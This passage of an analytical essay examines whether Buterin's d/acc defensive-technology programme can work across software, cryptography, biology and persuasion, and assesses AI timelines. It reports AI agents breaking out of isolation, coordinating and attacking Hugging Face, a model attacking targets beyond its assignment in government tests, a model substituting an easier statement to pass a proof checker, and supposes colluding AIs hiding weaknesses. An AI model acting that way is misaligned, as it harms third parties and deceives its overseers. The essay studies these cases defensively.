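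For def/acc, Clifford advised every team himself and admitted a few teams that already had a company. His outside advisers included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Microsoft became the exclusive cloud partner and offered the cohort's start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud credits.

### What Clifford dropped

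Clifford recommended Buterin's essay and quoted its passage about choosing the direction of technology, but did not mention decentralisation. Two of the questions he wanted founders to work on are still close to Buterin's concerns: how to preserve or amplify human agency in a world of powerful AI, and whether there could be "Community notes for everything". He also asked what tools governments would need against terrorists with better cyber weapons than their own, but not what those governments might do with the tools afterwards, which someone who insisted on Buterin's conditions would have asked.

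Microsoft's description of the cohort also lists democratic values and open institutions among the aims. Founders could therefore care about who holds power, but neither Clifford nor Microsoft required applicants to.

Clifford's silence may reflect how his company makes money. An investor who owns a tenth of a start-up needs it to become very valuable, and companies often become valuable by keeping control of what they make. Buterin's fund, Balvi, can require every project to be open source because it doesn't need the money back. A def/acc company could publish everything, but it would then need something else to sell. Governments and large firms are also the most likely customers for expensive defences, so a rule against strengthening central authorities would have excluded much of the market.

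### What the cohort has produced

There is little public evidence of what the programme achieved. Prince and Josh, two former interns at Entrepreneurs First, write in *hacking away at p doom* that the cohort created companies building defensive technologies, but they don't name any. On his website, Clifford describes the programme in the past tense and lists nine companies that Entrepreneurs First has funded, without marking any as def/acc. He says the companies built at Entrepreneurs First are worth a combined $16 billion or more, but most of that value is unrelated to def/acc, and a company's valuation is a poor measure of how many people it protects.

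Asymmetric Security is an example of this kind of company, though it is unclear whether it came from the def/acc cohort. Alexis Carlier, who had led AI security programmes at the research institute RAND, and Zainab Ali Majid, who had investigated break-ins at large companies, founded it in 2025. It uses AI to investigate cases in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account, usually to divert a payment. Entrepreneurs First, an investor in the company, claims that it does this faster and more thoroughly than anyone else, at half the cost of other firms.

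Asymmetric Security has raised $4.2 million and plans to move on to ransomware and attacks by governments, according to SecurityWeek. Carlier says the aim is to make AI "an overwhelming advantage for defenders". Cheaper investigations would help small businesses that can't afford one now. But investigations happen after a break-in, so they protect people mainly by limiting the damage and showing how to prevent the next one.

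The broad definition of def/acc also includes companies that do little about catastrophes. Chris_Leong, in *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, expected the programme to produce a wide variety of start-ups, some of which might reduce existential risk. Others might make diagnostic software or autonomous weapons, which he thought generally wouldn't increase that risk but might not reduce it either. He probably underestimates the danger of the weapons. They can defend a border, but they can also replace a dictator's soldiers, as Buterin fears.

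Prince and Josh make the best case for using start-ups anyway. They describe impact as magnitude multiplied by direction. People in AI safety usually worry about direction, but magnitude matters too. A charity can grow only as fast as its donors allow, while a successful start-up can draw on huge amounts of capital and talent. Suppose a start-up would have 100 times the effect of a small charity, with an even chance that commercial pressure makes its work useless. On average, it would still do 50 times as much good as the charity. But if the same pressure made the start-up as harmful as it would otherwise have been helpful, the average benefit would be zero. Prince and Josh admit that keeping a company pointed in the right direction is hard, and they offer no way to guarantee it.

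Their experience suggests defence had not become a priority for the whole company. They organised a hackathon for would-be founders of AI security companies, mostly without asking permission, and outside groups paid for it. They used the word "security" rather than "safety" to attract more people. More than 160 people registered, and about a dozen teams spent 12 hours on projects that had to contribute to AI safety and have the potential to become large businesses.

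### Giving defenders the first look

AI companies, unlike start-up funds, can help defenders by deciding who gets to use a dangerous model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

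Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them, and Anthropic said software makers had so far fixed fewer than 1 percent of those the model had found.

OpenAI's Daybreak is based on the same idea. OpenAI vets organisations that defend computer systems and gives them earlier or fuller access to models with strong hacking abilities. In both programmes, the company that built the model decides who counts as a defender.

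The value of a head start depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose defenders get a model three months before attackers have anything as good. They find a flaw on the first day and spend a month writing a fix. If a quarter of the remaining vulnerable machines install it each month after that, 56 percent will still be vulnerable when the attackers catch up. If automatic updates reach 90 percent of the remaining machines each month, only 1 percent will be. Early access therefore protects phones and web browsers, which update themselves, much better than old hospital equipment. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

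### Public and philanthropic money

The United States government has paid for a more open version of the same work. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but these results are still much better evidence than a company's description of its own product.

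DARPA chose the contestants, wrote the rules and paid the three winning teams $8.5 million. It also arranged for the finalists' systems to become open source, so a volunteer who maintains a small program can use them without asking an AI company for access. Attackers can use them too, but the defender has the advantage of running them first, before publishing the program.

The largest pledge came from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what it called AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the sum. If a fifth went to resilience, that would match the $5 billion Buterin suggested for defences against disease. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake of about 26 percent in OpenAI, so it will have the most to spend on protecting people from AI if OpenAI sells a lot of AI, and it would lose money if a slowdown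 hurt the company.

OpenAI has also invested directly in defence. It led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which plans to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare medical countermeasures in advance, according to TechInformed's *openai leads 15 million seed in red queen bio for ai biosecurity*. A plan for countermeasures is still a long way from a working drug. The project also shows why some defences can't be fully open, since a detailed map of the threats AI has made feasible would be very useful to an attacker.

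### Can the centre be trusted with defence?

One argument for these programmes is speed. Anthropic could give dozens of organisations its best model within days because it didn't need to consult anyone, whereas a decentralised project has to raise money from many donors and persuade volunteers to help. Training such a model also costs far more than Balvi has ever had. And a company that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who misuses it.

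Supporters of d/acc answer that the people at the centre may themselves be the danger. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin warned that putting all the power into one organisation could create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". None of these programmes comes close to that, but the break-in at Hugging Face started inside a leading laboratory, and vetting outside customers does not prevent that kind of accident.

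Central programmes also depend on a small circle of people whose interests overlap. In 2024, Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public agency with £1.4 billion for ambitious research, while running def/acc with a co-founder of Anthropic among his advisers. He later joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reports that he then gave up the chair, and that members of parliament wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict of interest. According to the headline, the safeguards lasted five days. The case doesn't show that Clifford did anything wrong, but it does show how easily the same people can end up funding defences, selling AI and advising governments.

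The objection applies much more strongly to some central programmes than others. Starlink stops working for a user when SpaceX switches it off. But a browser flaw fixed through Project Glasswing stays fixed even if Anthropic ends the project, and the fix protects people whom Anthropic would never have given access to the model. The same is true of the systems from DARPA's contest. A centrally run programme can therefore still leave people less dependent on others. However, people excluded from Project Glasswing cannot use its model to search for flaws in their own software. A hospital in Kenya benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody in Project Glasswing has a reason to examine the records system that only that hospital uses.

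### How much of this came from d/acc?

Buterin deserves some credit for def/acc. Clifford recommended his essay and adapted his label, and 80,000 Hours described the programme as inspired by the essay. But Clifford had already worked on the dangers of AI for the Bletchley Park summit at the beginning of November 2023, before the essay appeared late that month.

The larger programmes have origins that predate Buterin's essay. OpenAI offered $1 million in grants for AI-based cyber defence in June 2023, and DARPA announced its contest that August. For decades, security researchers have warned software makers about flaws before telling the public, and Project Glasswing extends that practice to flaws that an AI model finds in bulk. The general idea of putting protection first goes back at least to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Buterin's essay may have made some of these projects easier to explain or fund,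 but most of them would very probably exist without it.

Buterin's distinctive claim was that defences should also avoid strengthening whoever is in charge. Most of these programmes don't test that claim, because the people who run them never adopted it. If Project Glasswing prevents a wave of cyberattacks, that will be good evidence for building defences early, which Clifford and Buterin both want, but it won't show whether a more decentralised programme would have done better.

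## Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

D/acc assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers using the same technology. If AI favoured attackers no matter how much anyone spent on defence, Buterin's programme would at best postpone a disaster.

D/acc doesn't require defence to be ahead already. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that "offense-defense balance" can refer to how tempting, damaging or difficult attacks are. It argues that a single answer about which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal in either case is to move the balance towards defence. D/acc does need work on defence to produce advances that reduce the danger more than they increase it. This must hold in every field where an attack could be catastrophic, since a world with perfectly secure software could still lose most of its people to a biological virus.

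### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many contests, growing investment by both sides first helps attackers, who exploit gaps in the defences, and later helps defenders, who close them. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can march around it, but a wall twice as long closes the border. Doubling what both sides spend can therefore help the defender, even though the ratio between their budgets stays the same.

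Their main example for computers is the zero-day, a software bug that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N bugs, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The expected number that only the attacker finds is

A × (N − D) / N.

With 10 bugs and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Bugs each side finds | Expected zero-days |
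|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools have the same effect as more effort, so an AI that finds bugs would at first help attackers and eventually help defenders. Defensive work achieves very little when each side finds only a small share of the bugs. If a system has 1,000 bugs and each side finds 10, there is only about a 10 percent chance that both find any of the same bugs, so the defender has probably fixed nothing that this attacker would have used.

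The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same bugs, which helps the defender. In the extreme case where both find the same five of the ten bugs, the attacker has no zero-days, instead of 2.5 on average.

The model also leaves out new bugs, which programmers add every day. Suppose they add 10 a month, and each side finds a fifth of the bugs present in any month. Defenders fix the ones they find, so the number of bugs settles at 50, where defenders fix 10 a month. Attackers also find 10 a month, and defenders miss 8 of those. If better tools let both sides find nine tenths of the bugs, the number settles at about 11, and attackers find only one a month that defenders miss.

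But AI also helps people write more code. If programmers now add 100 bugs a month, attackers find 10 that defenders miss, more than they did before the tools improved. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of their bugs faster than new ones appear.

Some contests may never come to favour the defender. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. On average, two of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100. The attacker keeps gaining as missiles and interceptors increase together, unless the ship can fill the whole sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think unlikely. They leave diseases, and attacks that trick people, for future work. Their model still raises the question of whether defenders in those fields can cover every way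 in.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which focuses on organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, notes that the outcome also depends on whether companies pay for defence. A hospital that never updates its software stays in the first row of the table while attackers move to later rows.

### Buterin's case for secure software

Buterin thinks important software will reach the safe end of the curve. He made this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though cancer and even ageing become curable by 2029. He argued that a civilisation capable of such cures should also be much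 harder to attack.

Buterin accepts that a superintelligent bug finder would do great damage if only attackers had it. Once everyone has one, he expects developers to run it on each program before release, leaving attackers little to find. He makes two exceptions. Some flaws arise because it is hard to say exactly what people want from a program, and companies will tolerate bugs in unimportant software because they would rather add features. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

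His evidence for the trend is a chart of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool. The evidence is thin and covers only teams that use the best security methods. The rate per line is also the wrong measure if people write much more code, because halving the rate while writing four times as many lines doubles the number of bugs.

Buterin has a better argument against the scenario itself, which imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligence thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write code without fatal flaws, he says, superintelligence must be far less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be good at everything except computer security. However, it shows only that secure software would be possible, and every power station would still have to install it.

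If the most capable AIs were building these defences but working together against people, they could withhold a crucial defence or hide a weakness in it. Buterin partly concedes this when he says defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. His case therefore depends on defenders having AI that is nearly as good as the attacker's and actually works for them.

By September 2026 Buterin was arguing more broadly that cybersecurity is "naturally defense-favoring" once people organise themselves properly, as CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports. He was replying to Liron Shapira, an investor who warns about the dangers of AI and had predicted that it would undermine Bitcoin's security. Buterin argued that if AI can prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, it can also prove that a complicated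 program is secure. He added that nearly 90 percent of his wealth was still in cryptocurrency, which suggests he is sincere but is not much evidence that he is right.

### What a proof covers and what it misses

In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what a program should do and a mathematical proof that the program always meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof, so users need to trust the specification and the checker rather than read all the code.

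A proof can cover every possible input to a program, even when there are too many to test. For example, a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a trillion per second would take longer than the age of the universe. In the bug model, a proof eliminates a whole class of bugs without anyone having to find them one by one.

Computers have been able to check proofs for nearly sixty years, but people found the proofs too laborious to write. AI makes them easier to write. In a May 2026 essay, Buterin describes leaving a model to work on a proof unsupervised for hours, because the checker will reject a mistaken step. He expects AI to write very fast code that people can barely read, along with a proof that it behaves exactly like a slower, readable version.

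A proof doesn't protect against anything the specification leaves out. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Sorting is simple enough that most programmers would notice the omission, but Buterin says that a definition of security can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important.

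He also lists failures in formally verified software. In 2011, researchers found that a verified compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, could produce faulty instructions. Its mathematical model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. In 2025, another researcher found that a partly verified cryptographic library produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The mistake was in a part that nobody had finished verifying.

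Proofs written by AI can fail in another way. A model Buterin was using once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one, so the proof was useless even though the checker accepted it. Someone still has to read the final statement to check that it is the intended one, and Buterin admits that one of his own was barely readable.

Hardware can also undermine a correct program, for example by leaking a secret key through tiny electrical signals. A verified wallet will still send money to a thief who has stolen the owner's key or tricked the owner into approving a payment. Better proofs would push attackers towards hardware and people, about which defenders can prove much less.

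In May, Buterin wanted developers to concentrate on a small "secure core", such as the central part of an operating system, and give everything else as few permissions as possible. By September he thought they should verify entire programs. Several of the failures he had listed support this change, because they occurred outside the verified parts. But verifying more of a program means specifying more, which gives people more chances to specify the wrong thing. His approach is most convincing for software whose purpose is much simpler than its code, such as encryption, and least convincing for software that has to follow a person's unstated wishes.

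### AI and the mathematics of encryption

Even a correct proof that encryption is secure usually rests on an unproven assumption. One proof about the messaging app Signal shows that anyone who could break its key exchange by eavesdropping could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is extremely hard. If an AI found an easy way to solve that problem, the proof would still be valid, but the messages would no longer be secret.

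The signatures that protect cryptocurrency depend on the mathematics of elliptic curves. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that they might, in the worst case, fail within months. A common plan is to replace them before quantum computers can break them, and many of the replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In October 2026, Buterin warned that lattices may well suffer "serious hits from the next two years of AI math" (The Block, *Don't rush anything*, 2026).

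In CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*, Buterin thinks AI could weaken cryptography based on lattices or elliptic curves if it produces fifty years of mathematics in two. He compares this to what happened to RSA, an older system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Mathematicians found factoring methods far better than the obvious one, so RSA keys now need nearly 400 bytes rather than 64.

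He prefers to build on hash functions, which scramble data and offer less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. Hash functions are enough for digital signatures, but not for public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He recommends larger lattice keys for this kind of encryption, though they would protect only against modest improvements in attacks.

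Yehuda Lindell, who leads cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, is less worried and sees no evidence that elliptic curves are close to breaking, according to PSM7's *Бутерін попередив про загрозу ШІ для криптогаманців*. A month and a half later, however, Anthropic published theoretical lattice results that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found. The main result is a method that could let a quantum computer solve some lattice problems faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At the key sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Anthropic said the result was not yet a practical threat but had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices involved. Buterin called for backup methods.

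These results don't show that an attack on today's encryption is close, but they make his warning more plausible. They are also hard to fit into the bug model, because nobody knows how many mathematical shortcuts remain. A single discovery could help attackers against thousands of systems at once. Engineers could replace the broken method, but they couldn't protect messages that an attacker had already copied. Replacing it in a panic would also be dangerous. Buterin says he has lost more to mistakes while moving his own funds than to hackers.

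### Attacks and repairs in practice

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, show attack capabilities improving quickly. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that recent models had outpaced the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. In September, AISI reported on tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model successfully attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

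That is a large increase in what an uncontrolled model might do, but it doesn't show whether defenders with an equally good model would have stopped the attacks. DARPA's contest, in which AI systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found, is better evidence about defence, but nobody was attacking the software at the time.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked real systems at Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

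The victim therefore noticed the break-in within days, before the company whose agents were responsible did. But noticing a break-in is much less useful than preventing it, and a determined attacker could do a lot of harm in three days. The attack shows that AI agents can defeat the defences of a real technology company, but not whether they would still have succeeded if that company had first used hundreds of equally capable agents to search for its own weaknesses.

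Slow repairs are a more general problem. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that attackers had already exploited somewhere. Once a fix was available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of them. Mass attacks appeared on the internet after a median of five days. About 8 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired after a year. Halving the number every 55 days would have left only about 1 percent, so some organisations are much slower than the rest. These figures predate the models of 2026, which can help both sides move faster. But attackers can use a new tool without anyone's permission, while a hospital must check that an update won't break its equipment.

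The best reason to expect defenders to catch up is Bruce Schneier's argument, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, that finding a flaw is more valuable to defenders than to attackers because defenders can fix it permanently. He adds that this depends on AI becoming good at writing the fixes. In Project Glasswing, fixes lagged far behind discoveries.

Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed a record number of flaws, roughly 972, of which 112 were critical (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*). Microsoft may be running out of bugs to fix, or it may have more than anyone thought. Later updates will help to show which. If Microsoft finds half of the remaining bugs each month and adds none, the number fixed should fall to about 486 the next month and 243 the month after. If it stays near 1,000 for years with equally good tools, new code is probably adding bugs as fast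 as the company removes them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes that defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. This is much more achievable for one browser that updates itself than for all the world's software.

### Biology

A software company can send a fix to a billion machines overnight. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, while a virus copies itself. Suppose an attacker needs six months to design a virus and three to produce it, and a defender needs six months to design a vaccine and twelve to test and make it. If AI made design six times as fast for both, the attacker's time would fall from nine months to four and the defender's from eighteen to thirteen. The defender would then take more than three times as long as the attacker, up from twice as long.

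These numbers are invented, and defenders can do some of the work in advance. Even so, equal help from AI may still favour one side. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable AI may not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and warns that AI may increase it.

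An attacker also has to do physical work, and the best experiment on how much AI helps with this found no clear benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

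Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold improvement in novices' success, but not against a doubling. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

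The trial tells us little about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills and might benefit more from better ideas. It also can't show what newer models do. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product rather than a randomised trial, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, so the admission deserves some weight. No comparable trial of novices using 2026 models had appeared by October.

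Buterin proposes combining broad defences against biological attacks. Nobody can prepare a vaccine against every virus an attacker might design, but every airborne virus has to travel through air, so defenders may be able to limit its spread without knowing which virus to expect. In his response to *AI 2027*, he suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission eighteenfold (4 × 3 × 1.5).

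Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, spreads from each case to about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An eighteenfold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, just enough to stop an outbreak from growing. But the trials of air cleaning in care homes suggested reductions nearer 9 percent than 75 percent. With 9 percent, the combined reduction would be about fivefold, and each case would still infect between two and four others. The stronger equipment Buterin has in mind might do better. His figure for warnings is just as uncertain, because it depends on people staying at home when they get a warning from a device.

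He says that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if it expected the attack to partly fail. The risk of partial failure could deter an AI with a lot to lose, but it would do much less to deter a terrorist who would be satisfied with killing millions of people instead of billions.

Buterin also says his argument doesn't cover killer drones the size of mosquitoes or mirror life (hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones). He thinks neither could produce a sudden, complete victory. His defences work only if the attacker can't hack them all or persuade people not to use them, so success against disease depends partly on computer security and persuasion.

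### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are especially good evidence because people can tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

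AI's ability to persuade doesn't necessarily favour attackers. It could also help a doctor persuade a patient to take a useful medicine, or help someone talk a friend out of a conspiracy theory. But a liar can choose whatever story works best, without having to stay close to the truth as an honest person does. A liar with AI can also hold a million conversations at once, and may need to persuade only a few people who control money or weapons.

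To protect people from such persuaders, Buterin wants each person to have an AI on their own device that acts in their interest and warns them about manipulation. Taiwan's Message Checker, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. Suppose a human canvasser would persuade 4 people in 100 to send money to a fraudulent charity and an AI would persuade 12. An assistant that stopped half of those 12 would leave 6, still more than the human would have persuaded. It would have to stop two thirds to bring the number back down to 4.

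Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, so their results don't show how well such an assistant would work. Users would also have to trust the assistant's maker, as with any personal AI, because the maker could train it to influence them.

Buterin admits that getting everyone to adopt these tools quickly would be very difficult. He suggests that protecting politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough in an emergency. This group is easier to equip than a whole population, but attackers would concentrate on it. Officials who recognise a lie may also still have to answer to voters who believe it. Community Notes can correct some public falsehoods, but not those told in private conversations.

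### What would show that d/acc is wrong

The evidence supports different conclusions in different fields, so different results would count against Buterin.

| Field | Likely balance | Result that would count against d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Attackers gain for now, but defenders can probably win where software is well maintained | Break-ins keep rising at organisations that verify important code and install fixes promptly |
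| Encryption | Defenders are ahead, with a small chance of a sudden reversal | AI breaks current methods and their replacements faster than engineers can switch |
| Biology | Attackers probably have the advantage, and AI's effect on it is uncertain | Strong air cleaning, testing and vaccines together can't stop a highly contagious virus |
| Persuasion | AI beats unaided people, and nobody knows how well assistants would protect them | People with good assistants remain almost as easy to manipulate as people without them |

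For software and persuasion, the test has to involve people who use the defences. Otherwise Buterin could blame any failure on poor organisation, and no result could count against him. A wave of successful attacks on hospitals with ten-year-old software would mainly show that the hospitals had not followed his advice. A similar wave against organisations that had followed it for years and had AI as good as the attackers' would be strong evidence that he is wrong.

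A field can technically favour defence but offer little protection if its defences work in a laboratory and most organisations can't afford or manage them. D/acc is meant to protect ordinary people without a powerful authority to organise them, so a test of whether a field favours defence should include the cost and difficulty of using its defences.

Biology is the most important field because people can recover from most thefts and many lies, but perhaps not from an engineered pandemic. If a realistic combination of defences reduced transmission twentyfold in large trials, Buterin's case would be much stronger. If it reduced transmission only two- or threefold, and AI made engineered viruses much easier to produce, d/acc could still save many lives. But preventing a catastrophe would then depend on keeping attackers from getting the means to start one.

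## Can alignment research and defences be ready in time?

Buterin's critics in AI safety mostly accept that his defences would help. Their objection, which he called the most compelling he had received, is that the defences would arrive too late. People could build everything on his list if powerful AI were fifty years away, but the critics thought artificial general intelligence might be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, they argued, governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology, with regulations strong enough to upset powerful people. In January 2025, Buterin conceded that his first essay had made only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then proposed liability and the soft pause.

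In the critics' timeline, superintelligence arrives around 2031. Some forecasters now expect it several years earlier, which would mean a longer period without protection unless the protection also comes sooner.

### How much time is there?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most important new evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

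Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned this estimate into a forecast for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, then AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

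The forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The same calculation then gives an AI multiplier of about 1.1 to 2.5, and at the bottom of that range nothing very unusual is happening. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge which end is more accurate.

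Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may well overestimate how much a tool helps them, but 12 and 1.9 can both be roughly right. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times as fast cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent of the original. Research as a whole then goes only 1.8 times as fast.

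Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasters trust benchmarks too much. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on the real tasks that AI completes there. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict. This is a good objection, because benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers and much of METR's evidence comes from such tasks. The acceleration could still be real, since AI could be speeding up research with many short tasks that people still plan and check.

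Other forecasters disagree by decades. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

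| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
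| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The disagreement is partly about definitions. An AI could take over AI research long before it could replace nearly every lawyer and architect, though it might then build a successor that could. The institute's experts also gave their answers months before METR's assessment. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

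The early forecasts deserve caution too, because they keep changing. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed of its AI 2027 scenario. By November, it thought the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of that scenario. The group's view changed this much in three months and may change again, in either direction. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a good plan must work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

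### How long do defences take?

Vaccines can arrive quickly when scientists already have a suitable design. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months from design to distribution, and a year later more than half the world's people had received a dose. But scientists had spent years studying related viruses, and governments paid for factories before they knew the vaccines would work. The first malaria vaccine took much longer, because it targets a parasite that is far more complicated than a virus. It was created in 1987, and the World Health Organization recommended it for children across much of Africa 34 years later.

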